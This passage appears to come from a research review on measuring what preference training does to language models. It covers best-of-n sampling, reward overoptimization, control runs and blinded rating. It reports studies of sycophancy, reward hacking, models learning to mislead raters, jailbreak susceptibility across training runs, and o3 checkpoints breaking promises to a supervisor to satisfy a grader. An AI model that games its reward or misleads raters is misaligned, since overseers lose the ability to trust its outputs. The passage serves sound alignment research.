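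The formulas imply that the gold reward falls back to the SFT checkpoint's level at four times the KL divergence of its peak under best-of-n, and at e² (about 7.4) times under reinforcement learning. If the gold reward peaked at n = 64, for example, best-of-n answers would stay better than the SFT checkpoint's until n reached around 900,000. A study that uses 16 or 64 samples may therefore find little harm on average, even with a reward model that would cause obvious harm after heavy optimization.

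Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, and Gao and colleagues concluded that KL shouldn't be used to compare the amount of optimization between methods. The two methods looked more alike, though not identical, when the researchers plotted the gold reward against the smaller reward model's score. At low scores, reinforcement learning had the larger gap between the two rewards, but its gold reward eventually peaked higher. The sign of the difference between a trained model and a reward-matched best-of-n model can therefore depend on when training stops.

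Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in gold reward to answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, a reward model that has seen longer answers win may continue to reward length after it stops being useful. Selecting on a noisy score always overstates the gain in quality, but it need not reduce quality. If the score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance, then on average half of the gain in score is real and half is luck, and the true quality never falls, however large n becomes.

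The experiment covers errors in copying the gold reward but not errors by the judge itself, such as a hurried rater's preference for confident prose, because the gold model's scores are correct by definition. It is good evidence that best-of-n can exploit a reward model, but it doesn't show how often best-of-n misleads people.

### Overoptimization at inference

Interest in best-of-n has grown since then, partly because developers can use it to improve a finished model without training. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly general conditions, the average true reward either rises throughout, falls throughout, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises as n increases.

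This helps with designing a study, because if correctness is higher at n = 16 than at n = 4 and lower again at n = 64, it has passed its only turning point, and larger values of n will not reverse the decline. Sampling error can look like a turning point, so the differences need to be larger than the margin of error. The researchers also give an algorithm, HedgeTune, that finds the best n using answers that have both a reward-model score and a true score.

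Their second proposal, Best-of-Poisson, draws a random number of answers each time instead of a fixed n. The exact solution to RLHF's penalized objective multiplies each answer's probability by an exponential of its reward, and Best-of-Poisson comes within 0.007 nats of that solution. Researchers could use it to separate the effect of the objective from that of the training algorithm. If a PPO model misled raters more often than Best-of-Poisson at the same average reward, the objective alone would not explain the difference. The proof assumes that scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they are after conversion to ranks, but training runs often use raw scores.

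Aouad and colleagues asked how the amount of preference data affects the peak. In their model, the largest possible gain grows as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons that the reward model learned from and K is the KL divergence allowed. While K is small, more optimization helps. Once K passes roughly log M, the reward model has no more information to offer, and further optimization risks exploiting its errors.

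The researchers tested this with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and smaller reward models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 of its verdicts. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 assistant wrote 8,192 answers to each of 128 test prompts, and the researchers found the n at which the judge's score peaked. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the peak, compared with 57.1 percent for a straight line in M. A curve based on log M explained 99.0 percent, so this test can't distinguish the two curves, although √(log M) was a better fit for the larger reward models.

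Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √(log M) grows by only about 40 percent, so collecting 500 times as much preference data is an expensive way to delay overoptimization. The same curve also fit when the researchers replaced best-of-n with an idealized version of reinforcement learning that reweighted the 8,192 answers by the exponential of their scores. They trained no policy and used no human raters, so their results don't establish that PPO would behave the same way.

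*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes a pessimistic selection rule for best-of-n to limit reward hacking without changing the reward model. In a before-and-after study, this would be a treatment to test separately, because a reference model that corrects the reward model's errors no longer uses the same reward as the training run.

### Human ratings of best-of-n and reinforcement learning

*WebGPT* compares best-of-n and PPO directly. The researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate people who answered questions with a web browser, which is a form of SFT. They then trained a reward model on about 16,000 comparisons and used it for both best-of-n and PPO. Paid raters compared the answers of the 175-billion-parameter models.

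| Model compared with the SFT model | Share of comparisons won | KL divergence from the SFT model |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-64 | 68% | at most 3.2 nats, by the formula |
| PPO | 58% | about 12 nats |

The PPO model moved almost four times as far in KL as best-of-n but gained less than half as much in log-odds (0.32 compared with 0.75). Best-of-n would need about 440,000 attempts at each question to match that KL, and each attempt would require a new web-browsing session. Applying best-of-n to the PPO model brought little further benefit.

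By the reward model's scores, best-of-64 would beat the SFT model 98.5 percent of the time, but people preferred its answers 68 percent of the time. Some of this gap comes from the reward model's mistakes, and some comes from disagreement among people, who wouldn't always choose the better answer even if the selection were perfect.

The researchers suggest several reasons why best-of-n did better. It uses more computing power per answer, and one unlucky search matters less among 64 attempts. The reward model had learned mainly from answers by the SFT model and by best-of-n, so it was probably more reliable on those than on PPO's answers. PPO also needs careful tuning. The "before" model mattered too, because tuning the SFT model's training time and sampling temperature closed much of the gap the team had first seen between it and PPO.

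The ratings measure preference, so they can't show whether either method exploited the raters. The raters judged whether the cited sources supported an answer, but the researchers note that people found subtle fabrications hard to spot.

GopherCite, a similar system that supports its answers with quotations, is a second example. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) reports that best-of-n and reinforcement learning both clearly improved on SFT when raters judged whether each answer was plausible and supported by its quotation. Neither method made the models more truthful on TruthfulQA, because a quotation can support a false claim.

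GopherCite's SFT model was also an unusual starting point. The developers sampled answers from a few-shot prompted base model and trained only on those that raters had judged both plausible and supported. Because the SFT model had already learned from human approval, best-of-n and reinforcement learning would both appear to add less.

### Two reward models on the same answers

Best-of-n lets researchers change the reward and hold everything else constant with little extra compute, because they can score the same pool of answers once with each reward. Wen and colleagues, discussed in the previous section, had to train a second model to find out what a better reward would have done.

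In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) applied best-of-n sampling with the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. They drew 32 answers to each prompt from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful, and selected the best of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 32. They then repeated the selection with a "non-sycophantic" version of the same reward model, which they made by adding, before each conversation, a short exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed.

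They measured three kinds of sycophancy: feedback that became kinder when the user said they liked a text, answers that shifted toward a user's suggestion, and poem analyses that repeated a user's mistake about who wrote the poem. The ordinary reward model consistently selected more sycophantic answers than the non-sycophantic one. Both chose from the same answers, so the difference came from the reward models.

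Comparing best-of-n with ordinary sampling gave a different result. As n rose, selection by the ordinary reward model reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy, shifted answers and repeated mistakes. The reward model was worse than it could have been, but on those two measures it was still better than no selection. A study that made only one of these comparisons would have reached a misleading conclusion about the reward model.

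During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, however, the model became more likely to repeat users' mistakes about poems and to give biased feedback. The same reward model appeared to reduce one kind of sycophancy under best-of-n sampling and increase it under training. The change in weights may not explain this difference, because the two tests also began from different models and used different prompts. The helpful-only version of Claude 1.3 had already been trained against a reward model, so its best-of-n results measure only the effect of further optimization. A clean test would sample the best-of-n answers from the checkpoint where Claude 2's reinforcement learning began.

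In a harder test, Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user stated one of 266 common misconceptions. They instructed the helpful-only model to agree convincingly with the user and sampled 4,096 answers to each prompt. The third reward model was an oracle that always preferred a truthful answer.

On the hardest misconceptions, the selected answer was sycophantic about 75 percent of the time with the Claude 2 reward model and about 25 percent of the time with the oracle. The oracle fails only when none of the 4,096 answers is truthful, so about 25 points reflect the limits of the model that wrote the answers. The other 50 points are cases where at least one answer was truthful but the reward model scored a sycophantic one highest. Training alone couldn't have separated these two causes as clearly.

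Those figures come from a model instructed to flatter, answering the hardest questions. Across all the misconceptions, selection by the Claude 2 reward model reduced sycophancy, though by less than selection by the non-sycophantic version did. The reward model rated a persuasive sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95 percent of the time. When the correction came with an explanation, it usually rated the correction higher, though on the hardest misconceptions it still favored the sycophantic answer 45 percent of the time.

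### Effects that selection does not reproduce

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, used best-of-16 to find out which effects of RLHF come from the reward model and which come from how training uses it. They compared best-of-16 with SFT and PPO models, all based on LLaMA 7B. GPT-4 judged the answers against reference answers.

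The ranking depended on the task. For summaries of Reddit posts, best-of-16 ranked first, followed by PPO and then SFT, and the order was the same for news articles, which the models had not trained on. For general instructions, PPO ranked first on all three test sets and best-of-16 second. PPO's advantage was clearest on instructions with several steps, which differed most from the training data. The researchers didn't investigate why the order changed. They had trained the summarization models themselves but used another group's models for instructions, so the training procedure differed as well as the task.

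On summaries, best-of-16 and the SFT model lost the same amount of quality when they moved from Reddit posts to news. The reward model predicted people's choices almost as well on news (71.6 percent accuracy) as on posts (75.8 percent). The researchers infer that the drop in quality came from the SFT model, whose answers limit what best-of-n can return. PPO changes the model that writes the answers, so it can in principle escape this limit, but its quality dropped by about the same amount on this task.

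The loss of diversity is a clearer example of an effect of changing the weights. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues took one summary of each of 500 posts and measured how varied the wording and meaning were across the set. PPO's summaries were slightly less varied than SFT's, which suggests that the model had drifted toward a single style regardless of the post. Best-of-16 was at least as varied as SFT on both measures, so they conclude that the reward model alone can't explain the loss. A third measure, based on whether sentences imply or contradict each other, found no meaningful difference between the models.

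PPO also greatly reduced the variety among 16 summaries of the same post. A stronger KL penalty reduced this variety further, although it should have kept the PPO model closer to the SFT model. The researchers did not report this measure for best-of-16, which should also narrow the variety of answers to a single prompt.

For the instruction results, the SFT model had been trained on answers by OpenAI's PPO-trained text-davinci-003, so every answer that best-of-16 could select already carried some influence from earlier preference training.

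Best-of-n sampling sometimes improves accuracy more than training does. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained a 9-billion-parameter GLM model with PPO and tested it on four sets of mathematics, science and programming problems, where correctness doesn't depend on a rater. With a reward model of the same size and four answers per prompt during training, PPO raised average accuracy from 45.6 to 47.6 percent. Best-of-n sampling with the reward model raised it considerably more. The reward model could distinguish good answers, but PPO taught the policy to produce only some of them.

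R−S can therefore be small even when the reward model is useful or exploitable. If best-of-n raises correctness while PPO doesn't, the reward contains information that PPO didn't use, and a longer or better-tuned run might use it. If best-of-n raises approval of wrong answers while PPO doesn't, that run might learn to exploit raters. Researchers can check for either pattern before starting a longer run.

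## Controls for training data, training effort and chance

Best-of-n sampling isolates the effect of a reward model without changing the weights. Changing the weights has several effects at once, even when preference training starts from the exact SFT checkpoint used as the reference model. The model trains on prompts and answers that were not in its SFT data, and it takes many more gradient steps (small adjustments to the weights). The result also depends on chance, such as the order of the training examples. R−S includes the effects of all three factors, though none of them requires anyone's preferences. Researchers can measure each effect by training other models from the same checkpoint, each differing from the preference-trained model in one respect.

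### Imitating the answers without comparing them

As a control for DPO, researchers can run ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the same prompts and give the model one answer from each preference pair to imitate. They can use the preferred answer every time or choose between the two at random. With both controls, R−S splits into three parts:

R − S = (random − S) + (preferred − random) + (R − preferred)

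Here "random" and "preferred" are the scores of the models that imitated those answers. Random − S is the effect of training on new prompts and answers, regardless of which answers the judges liked. Preferred − random is the effect of imitating the answers the judges preferred instead of random ones. R − preferred is the effect of also learning what to avoid. If every run takes the same number of gradient steps, the controls also account for the extra training.

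The experiments that introduced DPO included the preferred-answer control. For summaries of Reddit posts, the researchers started DPO, PPO and the control from the same SFT model. GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summaries to human-written ones about 61 percent of the time, and the PPO model's 57 percent of the time. The control did not significantly improve on the SFT model, so new data and extra steps alone can't explain DPO's gain.

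Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) ran both controls in *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*. They started with an 8-billion-parameter Aya model that already followed instructions and wanted to reduce its harmful answers in six languages. Two larger models answered each prompt, and GPT-4 chose the better answer. Training the model to imitate the preferred answers improved safety by 7.4 percent over imitating random ones when safety prompts made up 15 percent of the data, and by 12.2 percent when they made up all of it. On general requests, the model trained on preferred answers beat the starting model in 67.4 percent of comparisons. Further training with DPO raised this to only 71 percent, so most of the gain came from imitation.

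The two results probably differ because the answers came from different sources. A model much like the SFT model wrote the Reddit summaries, so there was little to learn by imitating them. Larger models wrote the answers for the Aya model.

The same arithmetic applies to exploitation. In the Olmo 3 runs by Blank and colleagues, training on the preferred answers alone increased yielding less than half as much as DPO did, so more than half of the DPO effect came from the comparison with rejected answers. Splitting the imitation effect further would require a copy of the model trained on randomly chosen answers.

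### More supervised training

An SFT checkpoint may be undertrained, in which case more training of any kind would improve it. To test this, researchers can continue SFT from the same checkpoint for as long as preference training lasts. If six more passes through the SFT data raise approval by 5 points and preference training raises it by 8, most of the 8 points could come from longer training alone.

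Training effort is hard to match. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters by SFT and then RLVR, and tested them on seven mathematics benchmarks. In most of their experiments, one pass through a dataset gave worse results than two passes through half of it, although both take the same number of steps.

After SFT, a model trained for eight passes through the data was better than one trained for two passes through the same data, but it was visibly worse after both went through reinforcement learning. Across a set of Llama 3 8B models, the score after SFT explained only 43 percent of the variation in the final score.

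The best supervised model and the best starting point for further training can be different checkpoints, and a study may need both. InstructGPT's developers used a 16-epoch SFT model as a control for the amount of supervised training and started PPO from a 2-epoch model. Researchers can say that more SFT would not have done as well only if the preference-trained model beats the longer-trained SFT model.

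### Rewards that contain no preferences

PPO's training data contains only prompts, because the model writes its own answers. The closest control is therefore a second PPO run with the same prompts, steps and settings but a different reward. In their true-reward run, Wen and colleagues replaced a flawed reward with a sound one. A researcher can also use a reward that isn't based on quality, to measure how much of the change comes from reinforcement learning itself.

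Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, rewarded answers only for their length. The score was

1 − |length / L − 1|

where L is a target length. With a target of 156 tokens, an answer of 78 tokens scores 0.5 and an answer of 156 scores 1. The researchers ran PPO on 7-billion-parameter Llama models with this reward and, separately, with an ordinary learned reward model. They also tried sampling eight answers from the SFT model and keeping the longest. A panel of simulated raters, built from OpenAI models, compared the answers with the SFT model's on 500 prompts for each dataset. The table gives win rates against the SFT model, with the average length in tokens in brackets.

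| Dataset | SFT model | Longest of 8 | PPO, length reward | PPO, learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT questions | 50% (100) | 48% (141) | 56% (118) | 58% (230) |
| Stack Exchange questions | 50% (203) | 57% (249) | 59% (252) | 58% (257) |
| Assistant dialogues | 50% (59) | 52% (117) | 64% (98) | 63% (94) |

Each win rate has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the two PPO runs are indistinguishable on all three datasets. Comparing only with the SFT model would have made the whole gain look like an effect of the learned reward.

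Longer answers don't fully explain the length reward's success. On the WebGPT questions and the dialogues, the longest of eight SFT answers were longer than the length-trained model's answers but won only about half the time. Without the KL penalty, the length reward's win rates on those datasets fell to 53 and 51 percent. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty kept the model from repetitive padding, so it had to lengthen its answers by being more descriptive. Training with the length reward therefore measures the combined effect of PPO, the penalty and a reward for length. If the judges also like long answers, this control includes some of their preferences.

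A random reward avoids that problem. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained the base, SFT and DPO checkpoints of Olmo 3 with a random score between 0 and 1 as the reward for each answer. They used either 10,000 varied prompts or 100 mathematics prompts.

With 100 mathematics prompts, the SFT checkpoint's score on GSM8K fell from 86 percent to about 32 percent within 400 steps. Its score on MMLU fell only from about 65 to 62 percent, and its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from about 79 to 77. With the 10,000 varied prompts, all three scores collapsed at around step 400. The base model drifted toward random text first, then the SFT checkpoint, then the DPO checkpoint.

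Random rewards helped another model, Qwen2.5-Math 7B, become better at mathematics when the training prompts were few and all mathematical. With broad prompts, it barely improved on one mathematics benchmark and got worse on another. Clay and colleagues explain that a model gives its most likely answers most often, so those answers receive the most random rewards. Training then makes the model more accurate if those answers are mostly right, as with a model heavily pretrained on mathematics, and more confident in its errors if they are not.

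Researchers therefore shouldn't subtract a random-reward run's score from a preference-trained run's score as if the random-reward run measured the loss that training ordinarily causes. If preference training on those mathematics prompts had raised Olmo 3's score from 86 to 88 percent, the gap to the random-reward run would be 56 percentage points, but 54 of them would be damage that the random reward caused. The control is better suited to testing whether a gain could have happened without any preferences, as it could have for Qwen2.5-Math on narrow prompts.

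### Starting preference training from different checkpoints

All of these controls start from the same checkpoint as preference training, and a different checkpoint might give a different result. Aakanksha and colleagues tested this by running DPO from both the original instruction-tuned Aya model and the SFT checkpoint trained to imitate the preferred answers. In comparisons against the original model, the DPO model that started from it won 48 percent and the one that started from the SFT checkpoint won 71 percent. The SFT checkpoint alone won 67.4 percent, so most of the 23-point gap existed before DPO began.

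In reinforcement learning with automatic checks, the better starting model can end up worse. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 models that had learned logic puzzles under different versions of the SFT objective and then went through identical reinforcement learning. For Qwen3 1.7B, the version trained only on tokens to which the model already assigned high probability was the best after SFT but the worst after reinforcement learning.

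Zhang and colleagues blame a mismatch between the SFT examples and the student model's own writing. Another model, Qwen3-8B, wrote the example solutions, and some contain steps after which the student would rarely continue as the example does. Reinforcement learning uses the student's own answers, so it seldom revisits those steps. To address this, the researchers gave each token in the SFT data a weight that depends on how likely the student is to continue the same way. The table shows accuracy on a second set of puzzles after the same reinforcement learning.

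| Qwen3 base model | No SFT | Ordinary SFT | Reweighted SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 2.8% | 8.4% | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 2.8% | 13.1% | 38.3% |
| 4 billion | 8.0% | 49.5% | 59.8% |
| 8 billion | 15.0% | 53.3% | 61.7% |

The reweighted models didn't necessarily score higher than the ordinary SFT models before reinforcement learning, so their advantage might not show until afterward.

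SFT helped greatly here, but it doesn't always. Kang and colleagues found that SFT substantially raised the mathematics score of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, but that the model then scored lower after reinforcement learning than it did with reinforcement learning and no SFT. The tasks differ in that the model probably knew more about mathematics than about the puzzles when it started. Kang and colleagues propose predicting the score after reinforcement learning from the loss on held-out examples and the chance that at least one of many sampled answers is right. Zhang and colleagues tried the second predictor and found that it doesn't always rank the models correctly.

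In these comparisons the models also write different answers during reinforcement learning, so they learn from different data. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, removed this difference. They took two checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, one from the end of pretraining and one from shortly after midtraining began, and had each write a set of answers to arithmetic problems. They gave the answers random rewards and trained both checkpoints on each set, with 16 runs per combination.

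| Author of the answers | Model in training | Accuracy before | Average gain | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | End of pretraining | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| End of pretraining | Early midtraining | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Early midtraining | End of pretraining | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Early midtraining | Early midtraining | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained several times as much from identical answers and rewards. Checkpoints with the same score before training can also differ in how much they gain. Two others both scored 3.5 percent, but their best runs reached 8.5 and 55 percent when the researchers rewarded correct answers.

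These studies are about arithmetic and puzzles, so they don't show how much the starting checkpoint matters for misleading raters. But they give a reason to treat R−S as the effect of preference training on one particular S, and that effect may not carry over to a better-trained S.

### The two-by-two design

Researchers can test that dependence directly with four models: one with neither stage of training, one with SFT only, one with preference training only, and one with both. Writing N for the model with neither and P for the one with preference training only, the interaction is

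interaction = [m(R) − m(S)] − [m(P) − m(N)]

The first bracket is the effect of preference training after SFT, and the second is its effect without SFT. If the interaction is zero, preference training changes the measure by the same amount with or without SFT. In the earlier example of usable answers, preference training added 10 points after SFT and 40 points without it, so the interaction is −30 points.

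Aakanksha and colleagues trained all four models, but their "neither" model had already learned to follow instructions, so SFT here means the extra round of training on preferred answers. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers to prompts designed to provoke them, as judged by GPT-4 and, in brackets, by human raters.

| | Without DPO | With DPO | Effect of DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without extra SFT | 30.8 (56.7) | 22.3 (38.3) | −8.5 (−18.4) |
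| With extra SFT | 11.2 (25.6) | 14.4 (30.5) | +3.2 (+4.9) |

The interaction is +11.7 points with GPT-4 as the judge and +23.3 with human judges. DPO made the original model considerably less harmful and the SFT model slightly more harmful. If researchers started from only one of these models, their choice would determine whether they found that DPO helps or harms safety.

Whether two training stages interact often depends on the scale. If each stage alone halves a rate of 40 percent and the two together bring it to 10 percent, the interaction is +10 points in percentages, but there is none in ratios. Changing the scale can't remove the DPO interaction, because the effect of DPO changes direction.

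The SFT model may have had less to gain because it had already imitated the preferred answers from the same pairs that DPO used. Only 15 percent of those pairs concerned safety, so DPO may also have pushed the model toward fuller answers, including to harmful requests. The researchers report no repeated training runs for the four models. The 3.2-point rise is small enough that another run might not reproduce it, but the difference between the two effects of DPO is much larger.

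The false-positive rate would be the measure of exploitation. An interaction near zero would suggest that preference training teaches models to mislead raters whatever SFT has taught them. A large positive interaction would suggest that it does so mainly in models that can already write a coherent argument. The preference-trained model without SFT would be hard to produce, because PPO ruined the language of a model that had skipped SFT in experiments by Zheng and colleagues. DPO on a prompted base model, or after very brief SFT, would be more practical.

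### How much one training run can differ from the next

Most before-and-after studies train one model of each kind, and a second run of the same training might have produced a different one.

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured how much such models differ in which jailbreaks succeed against them. Jailbreaks are prompts that try to get around a model's safety training. The researchers pretrained three one-billion-parameter models on each of 25 datasets, using a different random seed for each of the three. A seed fixes the chance elements of training, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. Each of the 75 models went through the same SFT and DPO twice, with the examples in a different order, which gave 150 models. The researchers drew 20 answers from every model to each of 3,212 jailbreaks and recorded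 how often it failed to refuse. They calculated how similar pairs of models were in which prompts succeeded, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| What the two models share | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Same pretraining run, different order of SFT and DPO examples | 0.984 |
| Same pretraining data, different pretraining run | 0.811 |
| Different pretraining data and run | 0.779 |

Two pretraining runs on the same data produced models that differed almost as much as models pretrained on different data. When the researchers repeated one run from its original seed on their own hardware, the new model agreed with the original barely more than a model from a new seed did. A reference model therefore needs to come from the same pretraining run as the preference-trained model, and rerunning the recipe, even with the original seed, is a poor substitute for a missing checkpoint.

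The agreement of 0.984 is reassuring for studies that stay within one lineage, but it concerns which prompts cause failures, not how many do. Chang and colleagues attributed 49 percent of the variation in the models' average failure rates to the pretraining data, 32 percent to the pretraining run and 19 percent to the order of the SFT and DPO examples. These shares are uncertain, with a range of 11 to 37 percent for the last one. In only 67 percent of pairs was the most effective of 91 jailbreak templates against a model also the most effective against its copy with reordered examples. A striking example of a trick that fools raters may likewise be specific to one run.

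Reinforcement learning results can vary much more between runs. Mao and colleagues trained the early-midtraining OLMo 2 checkpoint eight times with random rewards, starting from 13.5 percent accuracy. Four runs finished between 59.0 and 77.5 percent. The average gain across all eight was 26.8 points, so the other four must have averaged between 8 and 17 percent, close to where they began. A researcher who trained once would have been equally likely to report a large gain or almost none.

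More questions can't fix this. If V is the variance that one question contributes, W the variance between training runs, q the number of questions and k the number of runs, then roughly

variance of the measured change = V/q + W/k

Suppose 100 questions give a standard error of 6 points, and repeated runs differ by a standard deviation of 5 points. With one run, the total standard error is 7.8 points. Using 1,000 questions lowers it to 5.3, but with a single run, no number of questions can lower it below 5. Five runs with the 1,000 questions lower it to 2.9.

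Repeating only preference training from a fixed SFT checkpoint shows how reliably it changes that checkpoint. Repeating SFT as well, as Chang and colleagues did, shows how reliably the whole recipe produces the result. Human ratings of every run would be expensive, but researchers can check all the runs automatically and ask people to rate answers from a few. If the runs differ widely on automatic measures such as correctness, answer length and the reward model's score, a result based on human ratings of a single run deserves little confidence.

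### More or less of the same training

Researchers can also compare checkpoints saved during a single preference-training run, without a separate control run. The checkpoints share the same lineage, reward and algorithm, and differ only in the amount of training, or dose. If preference training causes a behavior, more training should generally cause more of that behavior.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, did this with o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. They used checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run meant to improve its capabilities, with no safety training. They wanted to know whether the model had learned to do what it believes its grader, the automatic process that scores its answers, will reward.

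The researchers made two copies of each checkpoint and fine-tuned them on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. They then gave each copy coding tasks that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Gap |
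|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap between the two copies grew by 62 points from the earlier checkpoint to the later one. That figure also measures an interaction between the amount of training and the belief about the grader. Comparing two copies was necessary because the documents changed the earlier checkpoint's behavior. Both of its copies broke promises much less often than the checkpoint had before it was given any documents, perhaps because all the documents drew attention to honesty.

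A later checkpoint might simply absorb documents better. Højmark and colleagues tested this with documents about coding style, in which different authorities preferred different habits. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of other authorities as training went on. The gap between two authorities changed comparatively little when neither was the grader. Better absorption of documents would have widened both gaps. The researchers also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that other people had trained to cheat on tests. It shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model, which confirms that the method responds when training teaches a model to pursue reward.

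All the o3 checkpoints come from one run, so the same chance effects could influence all of them. The increase was stronger on some evaluations than on others. The rewards came from a capabilities run rather than from human raters, so the result doesn't show that RLHF has the same effect.

The design would work for preference training, though. Researchers could save several checkpoints between S and R and have raters judge them all blind on the same questions. Gains from learning the expected format would probably appear early and level off. If the false-positive rate kept rising after correctness stopped improving, the rise would be harder to attribute to format. In that case, a checkpoint saved when correctness levelled off would make a useful extra reference model.

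## Length, layout and sampling settings in blinded comparisons

Even well-matched models can write answers that look different. Blinding hides which model wrote an answer, but raters can still notice its length, whether it breaks off, whether it has headings and how confident it sounds. Any of these can affect whether they accept it. The researcher's sampling settings also affect what each model writes.

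### How each reference model looks to raters

| Reference model | Where answers stop | Length, headings and lists | Tone | Randomness at a given temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompted base model | Where a program cuts them off | Copied from the examples in the prompt | Copied from the examples | Usually highest |
| SFT checkpoint | Usually at a natural end | Learned from the SFT answers | Learned from the SFT answers | Usually lower than the base model's |
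| General-purpose chat model | At a natural end | Already influenced by raters' preferences | Already influenced by raters' preferences | Usually low |
| Model trained for one task | At a natural end, or at the length limit if SFT was brief | Learned from the task's examples | Learned from the task's examples | Depends on the amount of training |
| Best-of-n sampling | As for the SFT checkpoint | Whatever the reward model scores highest among the n answers | As for length | Same model as the SFT checkpoint, but higher settings give more varied answers to choose from |

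The prompted base model differs most from a preference-trained model, and much of the difference comes from the example answers the researcher chooses for the prompt. If the program cuts off the model's output too late, raters may also see the start of another question.

In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) used a Bradley-Terry model with added terms for formatting to analyze 137,113 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where people choose between answers from two unnamed models. An advantage of one standard deviation in bold text was associated with 19 percent higher odds of winning, compared with 9 percent for headings and 7 percent for lists. Each effect is modest. In an otherwise even contest, the advantage in bold text would raise a model's win rate from 50 to 54 percent, and all three advantages together would raise it to 58 percent.

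The links between layout and votes are correlations, and a model that organizes its answers well may also write better ones. The link with bold text was much weaker when people voted after several exchanges than after one. Before-and-after studies usually show raters a single answer, where layout seemed to matter more.

### When a difference in length is part of the effect

In this invented example, the preference-trained model writes long answers far more often than the SFT checkpoint does. The acceptance rates are for wrong answers only.

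| | Short answers | Short answers accepted | Long answers | Long answers accepted | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT checkpoint | 80% | 40% | 20% | 60% | 44% |
| Preference-trained model | 20% | 45% | 80% | 65% | 61% |

The false-positive rate rose by 17 points. If the preference-trained model had kept the SFT checkpoint's mix of lengths, its rate would be 49 percent (0.8 × 45 + 0.2 × 65), a rise of 5 points. The other 12 points come from the change in lengths.

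If the raters who supplied the preference data tended to choose longer answers, and the model learned to write more, then length is one way preference training made the model's errors more convincing. Adjusting for length would hide most of the 17-point effect.

Suppose instead that the contractors who wrote the SFT answers for these two models were told to stay under 50 words, and the preference data had no such limit. Almost any further training on that data would have made the answers longer, whatever the raters preferred. An SFT checkpoint trained without the word limit might already have had a false-positive rate of 56 percent, in which case preference training added 5 points. Including the other 12 points would attribute the effect of the word limit to preference training.

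The ratings are identical in both cases, so analyzing them can't show which one occurred. The control from the last section, a copy of the SFT checkpoint trained on randomly chosen answers from the preference pairs, can help distinguish them. If that copy writes long answers as often as the preference-trained model, the extra length came from the new data. If its answers stay short, the extra length came from learning which answers raters preferred.

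### Length control in a summarization study

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. They trained supervised models on summaries by the posts' own writers, then ran PPO against a reward model. Raters compared each model's summaries with the human-written ones. According to OpenAI's *learning to summarize with human feedback*, raters tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models came to write as much as the limit allowed.

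To control for length, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to the comparisons:

log-odds that raters prefer A to B = s(A) − s(B) + γ × ln(length of A / length of B)

Here s is a score for each model, and γ measures how much raters favor length. Setting the last term to zero estimates the win rate for summaries of equal length. If γ were 1, a summary 25 percent longer than its rival would gain 0.22 in log-odds, enough to raise a win rate from 65 to 70 percent.

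Adjusting for length lowered the 6.7-billion-parameter PPO model's win rate against the human-written summaries from about 70 to 65 percent, so most of its advantage remained. Length explained a larger share, about a third, of the gap between that model and the supervised model of the same size, which is the gap that matters for estimating R−S.

Both readings of that third have some support. The PPO model improved most on coverage, the amount of important information in a summary, and longer summaries can include more. The instructions also told raters to value conveying the essence of a post over being concise. On this evidence, some of the extra length was a real improvement that the model learned from raters.

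The reward model, however, favored length more than people did. Stiennon and colleagues had raters make small edits to improve summaries, then tested whether other people preferred the edited versions and whether the reward model scored them higher. When an edit shortened the summary, people preferred the edited version 76.4 percent of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6 percent of the time. Some of the added length may therefore have come from exploiting this error in the reward model.

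The choice of training data also partly explains the supervised model's brevity, since the model copied the habits of Reddit users. Training a supervised model only on summaries close to the length limit might have closed part of the gap without any preference data, but the researchers didn't try this.

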